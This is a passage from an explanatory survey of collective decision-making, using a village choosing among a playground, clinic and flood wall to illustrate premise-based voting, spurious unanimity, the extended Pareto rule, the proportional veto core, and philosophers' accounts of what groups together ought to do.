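Premise-based voting also rewards misreporting. Tom thinks the wall would hold but doesn't want it built. With the original two premises, he can stop it by voting that it wouldn't hold. People may also disagree about which propositions are the premises. Someone who is most sure that the wall is a mistake could start from that belief and, accepting that the wall would hold, conclude that the land isn't worth protecting.

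Conclusion-based voting follows the majority's view about the wall but leaves the premises undecided. That may be good enough for a committee that meets once and doesn't have to explain its decision. But if someone later applies to build houses on the same land, the committee has no view on whether the land is worth protecting.

### Pettit's argument for group-level reasoning

Members of most groups vote for their own reasons and never agree on a list of premises. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that these groups will still face the dilemma if they have a lasting purpose. To pursue that purpose, a group must make judgments about how to act, and these judgments form a record. Eventually the record implies an answer to some new question, and a majority may vote against that answer.

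Pettit gives the example of a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, a second would cut defence and spend more elsewhere, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is workable. But each vote goes two to one, and the party ends up promising more spending on defence and everything else without higher taxes.

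Pettit says a party that let all three votes stand would be a laughing-stock. Its policies could not all serve one purpose, and it would lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. So it has to make its judgments consistent, even when that means overruling the current majority of its members. It could do this by dropping an earlier promise, but if it always did, nobody would take its promises seriously. Pettit concludes that such groups will usually settle new questions by their past judgments, much as in premise-based voting.

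Pettit also concludes that a group of this kind is an agent with its own judgments and intentions. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had held that when we say a group believes something, we only mean that all or most of its members do. Pettit replies that majority views may be inconsistent with one another, while we expect an agent's beliefs to be at least roughly consistent. Another objection is that counting the group as an agent counts its members twice. Pettit grants that the group cannot exist without its members, but points out that it can hold a judgment every one of them rejects, as the committee did with three premises.

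Sosa (2008), in *What Is It Like to Be a Group?*, notes that the pressure on Pettit's groups to be consistent is practical, since a group gives up a contradiction because of what it would lose by keeping it. Sosa sees this as an important difference from a person, who seems to have a reason to give up a contradiction he notices in his own beliefs whatever the consequences. Sosa also sees a difficulty in saying that rationality is essential to such a group once it has become a person. A thing can't exist without its essential properties, so it is unclear how a group that already existed could acquire one.

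Pettit shows that a lasting group needs consistent judgments, but leaves open how it should reach them. The party could reopen the March vote, or let its leader settle conflicts, as List and Pettit say companies in effect do with their directors. A village that will decide about one plot and then dissolve its committee has no past judgments to stay consistent with.

### Two men who both expect to win

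Members can also agree on an action but disagree about all the reasons for it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each therefore prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths, or about 83 percent. Both put their own chance at 85 percent or more, so both prefer the duel. By the Pareto condition, the group should prefer it too, although at least one of them must be badly wrong about his chances.

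In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. His example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people support the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and customs that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The rest support it because they expect a little extra convenience and no threat to the old way of life. Each group would have reason to oppose the bridge if it shared the other's forecast.

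People can also support the same action for different reasons when their forecasts are identical. In a second version of the example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the old way of life destroyed but dislike making the poor more comfortable, because they fear that the poor will demand more political power. The "sentimentalists" want the poor to be more comfortable and regret the loss of the old way of life. Each camp thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge.

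### One set of beliefs and one set of values

The duel shows why Harsanyi's theorem needs everyone to accept the same probabilities. Suppose the group's utility is the sum of the two men's utilities. The duel is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, which is worse than no duel, so the group must reject it whatever odds it assigns. To prefer the duel, the group would have to give one man's utility more than five times the weight of the other's, even if it were certain that he would win.

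Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved general results of this kind. In Mongin's version, each member maximises expected utility using one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, and the group must do the same. If members differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, a group that follows every unanimous strict preference has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under the same conditions, no group ranking can satisfy the stronger Pareto premise of Harsanyi's theorem, which also covers indifference.

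Mongin reports that most writers respond by keeping the demand that the group be coherent and giving up the full Pareto condition. Some apply the condition only to final outcomes, once no uncertainty remains. Critics answer that outcomes are never really final. For instance, "no duel" might lead to a reconciliation or a long feud, and the two men could disagree about which is more likely.

Gilboa and colleagues propose a different restriction. They apply the Pareto condition only to options whose possible results have probabilities that all the members agree on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities. (Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights.)

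Surprisingly, the restriction limits what the group can believe. A simple case helps explain why. Suppose everyone thinks there is an even chance of rain. Then everyone is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must give rain an even chance.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a more permissive condition. Unanimity counts if some single belief would lead every member to the same preference, even if nobody holds that belief. No such belief exists for the duel, because the first man wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above five-sixths, and the second only if the first man's chance is below one-sixth. But if one villager puts the risk of a flood at 10 percent and another at 30 percent, and both would still want the wall if they put it at 20 percent, their agreement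 counts. The argument for treating beliefs differently from tastes is that only beliefs can be mistaken. Neither restriction excludes the unanimity of Mongin's cynics and sentimentalists, who agree about all the facts.

Agreement about probabilities can mislead a group too. Mongin describes an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each is then asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. If both drew white, each answers 10 percent, the chance that the other also drew white, and any average of their answers is 10 percent. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer from these answers that both balls were white, so the number was certainly even. The two people would work this out as well if they heard each other's answers, so the example is mainly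 an argument against averaging the beliefs of people who haven't yet shared what they know.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, think the mistake is to use one condition to settle both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should weigh its members' interests, which is a question of ethics. For the ethical question, they use events whose probabilities even people with very different beliefs nearly agree on. For example, villagers who disagree about how high the river will rise should still all assign a probability of about one half to the tenth decimal digit of its height in metres being even. When a Pareto condition is applied only to prospects based on such events, in the limit where the agreement becomes exact, the group must add up its members' weighted utilities, but its beliefs are not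 constrained. A separate condition constrains the group's beliefs but not its values. It applies to choices with only two possible results, which everyone ranks the same way.

### Does the agreement give the group a reason?

Mongin argues that spurious agreement counts neither for nor against an action. Whoever makes a recommendation for a group needs reasons for it, and the fact that people prefer something isn't by itself a reason. The members' reasons for their preference could justify the recommendation, but in a spurious case those reasons conflict. An adviser who recommends the bridge has to side with one camp, and the other camp's support then adds nothing.

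A unanimous vote could still have authority. Mongin separates the Pareto condition, which concerns preferences, from the democratic principle that political decisions are legitimate if they come from the people. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for that principle too, but not a serious enough one to call it into question. The villagers could therefore be entitled to build something even if their agreement isn't evidence that it is the best use of the land.

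Nehring defends the opposite answer for some cases. Two investors can share equally in a project that repays ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One investor gives the first event a 90 percent chance and the second a 10 percent chance, and the other investor does the reverse. Each therefore gives the project a 9 percent chance of success and expects to lose money. If they average their probabilities for each event, they get 50 percent for both, which gives the project a 25 percent chance of success and makes it a very good investment.

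Nehring thinks they should turn it down, even though their reasons are opposite. It is their money, and each already knows the other's opinion and remains unconvinced. Insisting on the 25 percent would mean overruling both of them for their own good. One defence of their choice is that reasonable people can disagree about probabilities, so their disagreement doesn't show that either has made a mistake. Another is that people have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

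The answer changes if the two are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences then don't count in themselves, and their opinions matter only as information about what would be good for the child. Nehring argues that the trustees may follow the combined probabilities on the two events, even if this goes against their shared view of the project. The duel is harder to classify. The men risk only their own lives, which may be a reason for others not to interfere, but it isn't a reason to think the duel better than peace. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the men's agreement, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

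Suppose all seventeen villagers support building the wall, ten because they expect a flood and seven because they are sure there won't be one but want a raised path to walk along. Nehring's argument supports building it if only their own interests are at stake. If they also hold the land for their children, they need to find out how likely a flood is. Either way, they will soon have to decide how high to build. The ten will want a tall wall and the seven a low one, so the village will need a view about floods, which it could avoid forming while everyone agreed on building the wall.

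## Serving every individual and every subgroup with one action

Seventeen villagers who disagree about a plot of land can't all get their first choice. Those who don't may still ask for something weaker, such as a decision that doesn't harm them, or one that doesn't override any large group whose members all agree. Several of these demands can be stated precisely, and the village can meet some but not others.

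### Harm, complaints and unanimous subgroups

One demand is that the action harm nobody compared with a baseline, and the obvious baseline here is leaving the plot empty. If every villager scores an empty plot at 0, none of the three uses harms anyone, so the demand rules nothing out. But if the seven already play football there and score the empty plot at 7, the clinic (B) and the flood wall (C) would harm them, and the playground (A) would be the only use that passes. If the four also enjoy the view and score the empty plot at 3, the playground would harm them too, and the village could avoid harm only by doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes because it is the baseline, so the demand favours people who like things as they are.

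A second demand, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, allows harm but compares people's objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes his theory, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and we compare their objections one by one. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, my burden gives me no reason to reject it.

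Scanlon applies this test to general principles, not single building projects, but the villagers can use the same comparison. Suppose we measure a villager's complaint against an option by how far that option scores below their favourite.

| Option | Each of the 7 | Each of the 6 | Each of the 4 | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the playground | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| B, the clinic | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
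| C, the flood wall | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The seven have the strongest complaint against the wall, but either alternative would give somebody a complaint twice as strong. If the seven are reasonable, they withdraw their objection. A village with a finite list of options can always meet this demand by comparing the strongest complaint against each option and choosing the option for which that complaint is weakest.

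The number of people with a complaint makes no difference in one-by-one comparison. If seven hundred villagers wanted the playground instead of seven, the playground would have by far the highest total score, but one-by-one comparison would still recommend the wall. Scanlon's defenders see this as an advantage, because many small complaints can never outweigh one person's much larger one. Critics object that the numbers should sometimes count. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, also argued that considering only individuals' objections goes wrong when some people start out much worse off than others. The table has a similar gap, since it records how much each villager would lose but not how badly off the loss would leave them.

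The results in the table also depend on which options are available. With the wall available, the four have a complaint of 10 against the clinic, and the clinic and the playground tie. If surveyors ruled out the wall, the strongest complaint against the clinic would be 4, and the clinic would do better than the playground. This change in ranking violates Arrow's Independence condition.

In Scanlon's own theory, complaints needn't be about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that distributes burdens by race. Distributing them at random could burden just as many people just as heavily, but the racist principle also treats its victims as having a lower status. A score for a playground wouldn't capture that kind of objection.

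The third demand is that no subgroup should unanimously prefer another option to the one the village chooses. Taken literally, this is far too strong. A single villager is a subgroup, so the village would have to choose every villager's favorite option. Even if only majorities count, the village's cycle shows that a group can't always meet this demand, because whatever the village builds, two blocs both prefer the same alternative.

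Adding up strengths doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose each pair of blocs, instead of insisting on unanimity, picks the option with the highest total among its own members:

| Subgroup | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 and the 6 | 70 | 102 | 89 | B, the clinic |
| The 6 and the 4 | 8 | 60 | 94 | C, the flood wall |
| The 7 and the 4 | 78 | 42 | 75 | A, the playground |

The three overlapping subgroups again want three different things, although everybody now accepts the same strengths and the same way of combining them.

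### Agreement between disjoint subgroups

A weaker requirement is that the village respect agreement between subgroups. Under the *extended Pareto rule*, if two disjoint subgroups both prefer X to Y, the combined subgroup must also prefer X to Y. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, credit the rule to a 1974 work by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. The rule implies the ordinary Pareto condition, since we can build any group by adding one person at a time.

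The word "disjoint" is essential. Suppose Mina, Omar and Ruth live in a row, and the council proposes moving the bus stop to Omar's gate, which would change their scores by −2, +3 and −2. Mina and Omar would together gain 1, as would Omar and Ruth, but all three together would lose 1. If the council consulted the two pairs separately, both would support a move that makes the group worse off.

Adding the two pairs' gains gives 2, but this mistakenly counts Omar's 3 points twice. Subtracting the extra 3 gives the true total of −1. In general, the total for two overlapping subgroups combined is the sum of their separate totals minus the total for the members they share. If both subgroups gain and their shared members don't gain overall, the combined group must gain too. The combined group can lose only if the shared members gain overall, as Omar does here.

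The same thing can happen in the village on a larger scale. Choosing the clinic over the wall gives everyone in the blocs of seven and six 1 extra point, and costs each of the four 10 points. We can form four subgroups, each made up of the thirteen people who gain and one of the four who lose. Every subgroup gains 13 points and loses 10, so it prefers the clinic. Together the four subgroups include everybody in the village, but the village as a whole prefers the wall by 27 points, because the same thirteen people belong to all four subgroups and their gains count only once in the village's total.

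Nothing like this can happen when we divide the village into disjoint subgroups, because their totals add up to the village's total. Since the wall has the highest total, for any given rival at least one subgroup must prefer the wall. This gives the losing side only a weak guarantee, since the subgroup that prefers the wall may be small and feel strongly.

### Sixteen comparisons

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, showed that a group obeying the extended Pareto rule can set all the weights by comparing only a few pairs of people.

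Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, explain how a comparison might work. Suppose Mina and Omar could win a grant of up to $1,000. Mina thinks $500 for certain is as good as a 50 percent chance of the full amount, while Omar thinks it is as good as a 75 percent chance. They compromise on 55 percent. By the extended Pareto rule, the pair's utility has to be a weighted average of their individual utilities, and 0.55 is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75. So they have also agreed, perhaps without noticing, to give Mina four times Omar's weight.

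That one agreement determines all their others. If Mina values $200 at 0.20 and Omar values it at 0.40, the pair must value it at 0.24. Suppose they valued it at 0.32 instead and had to choose between two gambles. The first offers a 60 percent chance of $500. The second offers a 75 percent chance of $200 and a 12 percent chance of $1,000. Mina prefers the first gamble by 0.30 to 0.27, and Omar prefers it by 0.45 to 0.42, but as a pair they would prefer the second by 0.36 to 0.33.

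Now suppose Omar and Ruth make a similar agreement. We can treat the three neighbours as the pair of Mina and Omar joined by Ruth, so the group must keep the ratio of weights that Mina and Omar chose. We can also treat them as the pair of Omar and Ruth joined by Mina, so the group must keep that pair's ratio too. These two ratios determine the relative weights of all three people.

For a group of *n* people, *n* − 1 comparisons are enough if they form a *spanning tree*, which links everyone without loops. The village would need 16 comparisons, although it contains 136 pairs. Every subgroup's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and each person has the same relative weight in every subgroup they belong to.

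Any comparison beyond these creates a loop, and the rates around a loop must be consistent. If two of Mina's points count as one of Omar's, and three of Omar's count as one of Ruth's, then six of Mina's must count as one of Ruth's. Baucells and Shapley call this a "no arbitrage" condition, because exchange rates between three currencies must be consistent in the same way. If Mina and Ruth separately agreed on a rate of four to one, the extended Pareto rule would fail for some choice. Overlap is useful here because Omar's membership in both pairs puts Mina and Ruth on a common scale.

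Consistent weights aren't necessarily fair. In a worked example with four people, Baucells and Sarin derive weights of 1, 1.5, 0.25 and 0.75 from three agreements. The second person counts for six times as much as the third, although those two made no agreement with each other, because the third conceded a lot to the first. If the village set its weights this way, a stubborn negotiator could gain influence over every later decision. Baucells and Sarin leave it as an empirical question whether the choice of pairs systematically affects the weights. They advise people to revisit their agreements if they dislike the resulting ranking.

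The theorem also requires people's utilities to differ enough that no one's is a weighted combination of two other people's, even if some weights are negative. The village's scores fail this condition, because members of the same bloc have identical scores and three options are too few for any three people to satisfy it. To meet the condition, the village would have to compare people over a longer list of outcomes.

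Baucells and Samet later showed that a group can build its ranking from those of larger subgroups instead of pairs. Suppose the parents' association, the choir and the river committee can each rank every gamble, each shares a member with at least one of the others so that all three are linked, and every villager belongs to at least one of them. Then the whole village can rank every gamble too. This requires a stronger condition, that for each person there are two prospects between which only that person has a preference. Repairing or not repairing each person's roof would provide such a pair if nobody cares about anyone else's roof. The condition fails again with only three uses for a plot, since seventeen people would need at least eighteen outcomes.

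Baucells and Samet give an example with four people in which the weaker condition isn't enough. The utilities of any three are suitably different, but those of all four are not. The first two people can rank everything together, and so can the last three. Both groups include the second person, but the four together still can't rank everything.

Some arguments for relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's scores to the same range before adding them, also use the extended Pareto rule. Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, derived relative utilitarianism from this rule, equal treatment of people, and a weakened Independence condition. But Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, found a counterexample to part of Dhillon's first theorem.

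### Vetoes in proportion to size

Weights protect a subgroup only if its members' gains and losses are large enough to affect the total. Another approach lets subgroups rule options out. In 1978, the economist Dennis Mueller proposed *voting by veto*. Each voter adds one proposal to a list that already includes the status quo, and then the voters take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. Seventeen villagers would strike out seventeen of eighteen options, and nobody would end up with their worst one. But the result can depend on who goes first, and the number of options must be one more than the number of voters.

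Hervé Moulin removed both restrictions in 1981 by giving vetoes to subgroups. His idea, as *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) summarises it, is that a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the options. With *n* voters and *m* options, a subgroup of size *t* can veto ⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1 options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Five or fewer villagers therefore get no vetoes, six to eleven get one, and twelve or more get two.

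A subgroup *blocks* an option if its members all prefer every option in some set to it, and they have enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The *proportional veto core* contains the options that no subgroup blocks. In the village:

- The six rank the playground last. Their one veto is enough to strike it out, so they block it.
- The seven rank the wall last and block it in the same way.
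- The four rank the clinic last, but they have no veto.
- The seven and the four agree that the playground is better than the clinic. To force the playground through, they would have to strike out both the clinic and the wall. That takes twelve people, and there are only eleven of them.

Only the clinic is in the core. The core can yield a recommendation even when majorities form a cycle, because eleven of the seventeen people can't dictate the result.

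Moulin proved that the core is never empty, and the following procedure, which always finds a member of the core, helps to show why. Each option starts with 17 points. For three minutes, every villager removes points from their least favourite remaining option at a rate of one per minute. The seven can remove 21 points between them, so the wall runs out after about 2.4 minutes. The six can remove 18, so the playground runs out after about 2.8. The clinic loses its last point only when the three minutes are up. More generally, a subgroup that blocks an option can remove more points than there are in all the options outside its preferred set. It would therefore eliminate the blocked option before the end, so the last option to run out can't be a blocked one.

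Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, introduced a procedure of this kind because voters acted in sequence in Moulin's own method, and their order could change the winner. They also found an efficient way to compute the whole core without checking every subgroup. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes a closely related test. In the village, each person gets three points to place on options they like no better than the clinic. The clinic is in the core if they can place exactly 17 points on each option. The seven put 17 points on the wall and 4 on the clinic, the six put 17 on the playground and 1 on the clinic, and the four put all 12 of theirs on the clinic. The wall fails the same test because the seven would have to put all 21 of their points on it.

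Members of a blocking subgroup must agree on what they would prefer instead. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger core that drops this requirement, so each member only has to prefer enough other options, whichever they are. Suppose one person ranks three options X over Y over Z, and another ranks them Z over Y over X. Each can veto their last choice, and together they can also reject Y, because each prefers something to it. That leaves no options, so it isn't always possible to satisfy every subgroup that agrees only in disliking a proposal.

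### What the veto core protects

Ianovski and Kondratev begin with 100 people, of whom 60 rank X over Y over Z and 40 rank Y over Z over X. A majority prefers X to both Y and Z, but the core contains only Y. Ianovski and Kondratev think either X or Y could be the right choice, depending on the situation. For example, a president whom 60 percent of the public constantly opposed would achieve little, so X is better in a presidential election. But Y is better for choosing a meeting time, since X would leave the hall half-empty, and for choosing terms to end an armed conflict, since X probably wouldn't stop the fighting.

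The village's result shows how limited the protection is. The clinic is the worst option for the four, who score it at 0, but they are too few for the core to protect them. The seven can veto the wall even though they score it at 5, because the core uses only rankings. So the core excludes the wall, which has the highest total and the weakest complaints against it.

Small changes can also reverse the recommendation. If one of the six adopted the four's ranking, the remaining five could no longer veto the playground. Twelve people would then prefer the playground to the clinic, enough to block the clinic, and the core would contain only the playground.

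In other cases the core contains more than one option, so the group still needs another rule to choose among them. Ianovski and Kondratev found that with many voters, few options and every ranking equally likely, the core contains half the options on average.

A more serious problem is that the number of vetoes depends on how people list the options. Suppose somebody proposes a second, slightly smaller playground, which everybody ranks just below the first. With four options, the six still have only one veto, so they can't strike out both playgrounds. But the eleven people who prefer either playground to the clinic now have two vetoes, so they can strike out the clinic and the wall. The core now contains only the original playground, although nobody has changed how they rank the original three options.

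One remedy is to give options different weights. If the two playgrounds shared a third of the total weight between them, the clinic would win again. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses weights because its options are the unlimited number of statements that a language model might write for a divided population. The weight of a set of statements is the probability that the model would produce one of them. If the model wrote a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insulted a minority, even a small minority could block the insults.

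When the options are endless, there may always be a better one, so the exact core can be empty. Chooi and colleagues therefore require a blocking subgroup to exceed its usual threshold by a small margin. They show that the number of statements and people a group must sample depends on this margin, not on the size of the population. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Someone still has to choose the weights, and they acknowledge that this choice must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

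*k-Approval Veto* (2025) uses weights to balance minorities against majorities. An option's weight depends on how many voters rank it among their top *k*. When *k* equals the number of options, all weights are equal and the result is Moulin's core. When *k* is 1, only first-place rankings count. In the village example, this gives the playground enough weight for its eleven supporters to block the clinic, and only the playground remains. When *k* is 2 or 3, only the clinic remains.

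Protecting minorities can leave the group as a whole worse off. To measure this, theorists treat voters and options as points in a space and add up the voters' distances from the winner. A rule that uses only rankings and no randomness can't guarantee a total distance below three times the lowest possible. According to Rossi, weighting by first places guarantees at most three times the lowest total, while Moulin's core can reach 2*m* − 1 times with *m* options, or five times with three. But weighting by first places can let an option survive even though everybody prefers another one. Rossi shows that adding a tiny amount to every option's weight prevents this without weakening the guarantee.

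Two papers from November 2026 extend the veto core to groups that don't have to settle on a single option. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, consider groups that choose several options, such as a department adopting ten binding rules for supervising doctoral students. Each subgroup can limit how many of the rules it dislikes are adopted. Aziz, Guo and Lederer prove that an acceptable set always exists, but checking whether a given set is acceptable is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to check every case. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, extend the idea to complete rankings, where a subgroup can't exclude an option but can limit how high it is placed.

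### Taking turns, dividing and drawing lots

A group that makes many decisions can compensate the losers later. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) studies rules that give more weight to people who have lost before. Suppose the village shows one film a week, and the same blocs of seven, six and four always disagree, each wanting its own kind of film. Under one such rule, a person who has won n times has a vote worth 1/(n + 1). The seven win the first week. Their votes are then worth 3.5 in total, so the six win the second. In the third week the totals are 3.5, 3 and 4, and the four win. After seventeen weeks, the blocs have chosen seven, six and four films.

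This rule is proportional when people's wishes stay the same, but someone who has won often may later have to wait indefinitely for another win. Another rule adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after a win. Under this second rule, no one in a village of seventeen can lose 32 decisions in a row, but the rule isn't proportional. Lackner and Maly report that a more complicated rule is proportional and also limits losing streaks.

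The village can't take turns with a flood wall, and a third of a wall won't hold back a river. It might compensate the losers, for example by putting swings behind the wall. But that is a new option, which the villagers would have to rank along with the rest, and it isn't available if the plot is too small for both.

A lottery can at least divide the chances, as Diamond wanted. The earlier draw between the playground and the wall also lowers the strongest complaint before the result is known, to about 3.6, compared with 5 if the wall is certain. If the playground wins, the strongest complaint rises to 10.

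Comparing complaints before the draw can also favor a policy that saves fewer people. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or five others, and anyone not saved will die. All six have equally strong complaints, so a coin toss, which gives each an equal chance, may seem the only policy that all could accept. But it saves three people on average, while going straight to the five saves five. Parfit raised this kind of case against Scanlon's refusal to add up people's complaints.

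For subgroups, a lottery does less than one might hope. Whatever odds the village chooses, some majority would unanimously prefer different ones:

- If the playground has any chance of winning, moving some of that chance to the wall gives the six and the four a better prospect.
- If the playground has no chance but the wall has some, moving some of the wall's chance to the clinic is better for the seven and the six.
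- If the clinic is certain, giving the playground a chance is better for the seven and the four.

This argument uses only the rankings, so it holds however strongly the villagers feel.

A lottery can meet a weaker demand, that no fixed use of the plot beats it on average. The villagers could draw from a bag of seventeen balls, nine for the playground, three for the clinic and five for the wall. Averaged over the possible draws, as many villagers prefer the drawn use as prefer any given fixed use. But the six and the four would still like to swap one of the playground's balls for one of the wall's. And whichever use is drawn, some majority will prefer a different one.

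## What people ought to do together when groups share members

Whatever the village builds on its plot, some majority would prefer something else, but that preference doesn't determine what the villagers ought to do. A *group ought* is a claim about what several people ought to do as a unit, such as "The villagers together ought to build the wall." It differs from "Each villager ought to help build the wall," which is about each person individually. Someone who belongs to several groups may face several group oughts, and may be unable to do their part in all of them.

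### When the group does wrong but nobody in it does

Suppose a million people are in danger, and Mina and Omar can each pull lever A or lever B. If both pull A, they save a hundred people. If both pull B, they save everyone. If they pull different levers, everyone dies. Both are stubborn, and both pull A.

*What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz, 2016) takes the structure of this case from Allan Gibbard. Given that Omar will pull A, Mina does the most good she can by pulling A too, and the same is true for Omar given that Mina will pull A. Yet it seems obvious that they should have pulled B. Dietz concludes that Mina and Omar *together* had a decisive reason to pull B, because doing so would have saved 999,900 more people.

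Explanations that mention only individuals seem to fail. If each of them ought to pull B no matter what, then Mina ought to pull B even when Omar is certain to pull A and everyone would die as a result. If each ought only to match the other, they did nothing wrong. Yet the result was within their control, so it was not merely unfortunate. The philosopher Frank Jackson made this point about similar cases in "Group Morality" (1987), writing that it would be a mistake to think of them as natural misfortunes, like a flood.

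Dietz makes the same kind of argument about harm, using a case adapted from Derek Parfit. Two people shoot an innocent man, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter changes whether he dies. Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Dietz thinks this is hard to explain unless the shooters also do wrong as a group. Suppose a man's body already produces enough of some chemical to make him ill, and you offer him food that contains more of it. The food and his body together cause the illness, but you have done nothing wrong. So in the shooting case it matters that the other contribution comes from a person and not from nature.

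Parfit also studied cases in which each person does what best serves their own aims, yet everyone's aims are served less well than they could have been. Mina is an electrician with a leaking roof, and Omar is a roofer with faulty wiring. Each has one free day. For each of them, a day of their own work on their house is worth 2, and a day of the other's work on it is worth 3. Whatever Omar does, Mina gains 2 by working on her own house and nothing by working on his. Omar is in the same position, so each ends up with 2, when both could have had 3 by working on each other's houses.

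This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it doesn't depend on selfishness. If the houses belonged to their parents, and each person put their own parents first, both sets of parents would do worse. Parfit called a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if people achieve the aims it gives them less well when everyone follows it. He thought a moral theory with this defect needs revision. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), Mark Budolfson uses examples to argue that morality can be self-defeating in this way after all.

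Dietz thinks that if Mina and Omar discussed it and *agreed* to stay at home, their agreement would be self-destructive as well as unfriendly, because a group has a reason to do whatever would be better for all its members. This principle is close to the Pareto condition, but it applies to what people do rather than to how a rule ranks options.

### Which groups can bear an ought

Dietz holds that any set of people can have things they ought to do as a group if they could make a sincere agreement and carry it out, even if they never do. Each villager could therefore belong to as many as 65,535 such groups of two or more people.

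Collins's *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* considers a much smaller class of groups, those with a procedure for making decisions, like Pettit's group agents. If a university has a duty to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies, its members have duties to use their roles to get the necessary jobs assigned, and then to do them. Collins argues that the university's duty is more than the sum of these, because only the university can reliably coordinate everyone's work. But if the university fails in its duty, some member must have failed in theirs at some point, though perhaps blamelessly. Mina and Omar have no such decision procedure, so it doesn't follow that one of them did wrong.

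Some philosophers try to derive the duties of unorganised groups from those of their members, such as a duty to get organised or to be ready to help if others will. In Campbell and Torpman's collection, Vuko Andrić warns that this can become circular. If the group's duty comes from the members' duties, we can't define the members' duties as duties to help the group do its duty. Andrić also finds problems with the obvious ways to avoid the circle. For example, we could describe the group's action as the one with the best results, but the best action is not always a duty.

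### From the group's reason to a member's reason

Dietz argues that even if a group ought to do something, it doesn't follow that each member ought to do their part, because the others may not cooperate. If Mina and Omar ought to paint a house together and Omar's job is to mix the paint, he has no reason to keep mixing after Mina has gone home. In the lever case, doing his part alone would kill everyone.

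Jackson proposed more cautiously that if a group act is right and the group actually performs it, then each member's part in it is right. Dietz thinks this is still too strong. Suppose Mina and Omar are about to save two strangers when Omar learns that his own child is in danger elsewhere. The pair ought to save the two strangers, but Omar ought to leave and save his child.

In *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, Dietz (2021) defends this verdict against two replies. The first is that Omar's special reason to save his child becomes a reason for the pair. But if the two people in danger were Mina's children, the pair would acquire her reasons too, and these would presumably be stronger. It would still seem right for Omar to save his own child. The second reply is that a group has no reason to do anything that a member has decisive reason not to join. Dietz answers that the pair surely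 ought to save the strangers rather than spend the day playing checkers, so it must have some reason to save them. This does not prove that the pair ought to save them all things considered, and Dietz concedes that it might have no moral *obligation* to do so.

Dietz therefore accepts a weaker link between a group's reasons and its members' reasons. If some fact gives a group a reason to act, and the group will act if a member does their part, then that member has a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it. The member also can't count the same benefit twice. If Omar could save one person with Mina or another person by himself, the joint rescue doesn't count for more just because the pair also has a reason to do it.

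This theory implies that a group's general reasons to do good never change what a member ought to do, at least if the others are willing to agree to different plans. If saving someone depends on Omar's help, he already has a reason to help as an individual. If the person will survive whatever Omar does, the group can count the rescue as its achievement whichever plan he joins, so the group's reason to save them supports all his options equally. The theory therefore doesn't help someone who doubts that one more sandbag will make any difference to a flood.

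Other group reasons can give members reasons of their own. If the second shooter will fire, the first has a reason not to, because otherwise they will have killed a man together. If Omar will fix Mina's roof, she has an extra reason to fix his wiring, because the exchange is better for both of them. Dietz adds that the group's reasons to do good matter even when they don't change a member's duty. Two people who each do the most good they can, given what the other does, may both pull A, but if they also do the most good they can as a pair, they will both pull B.

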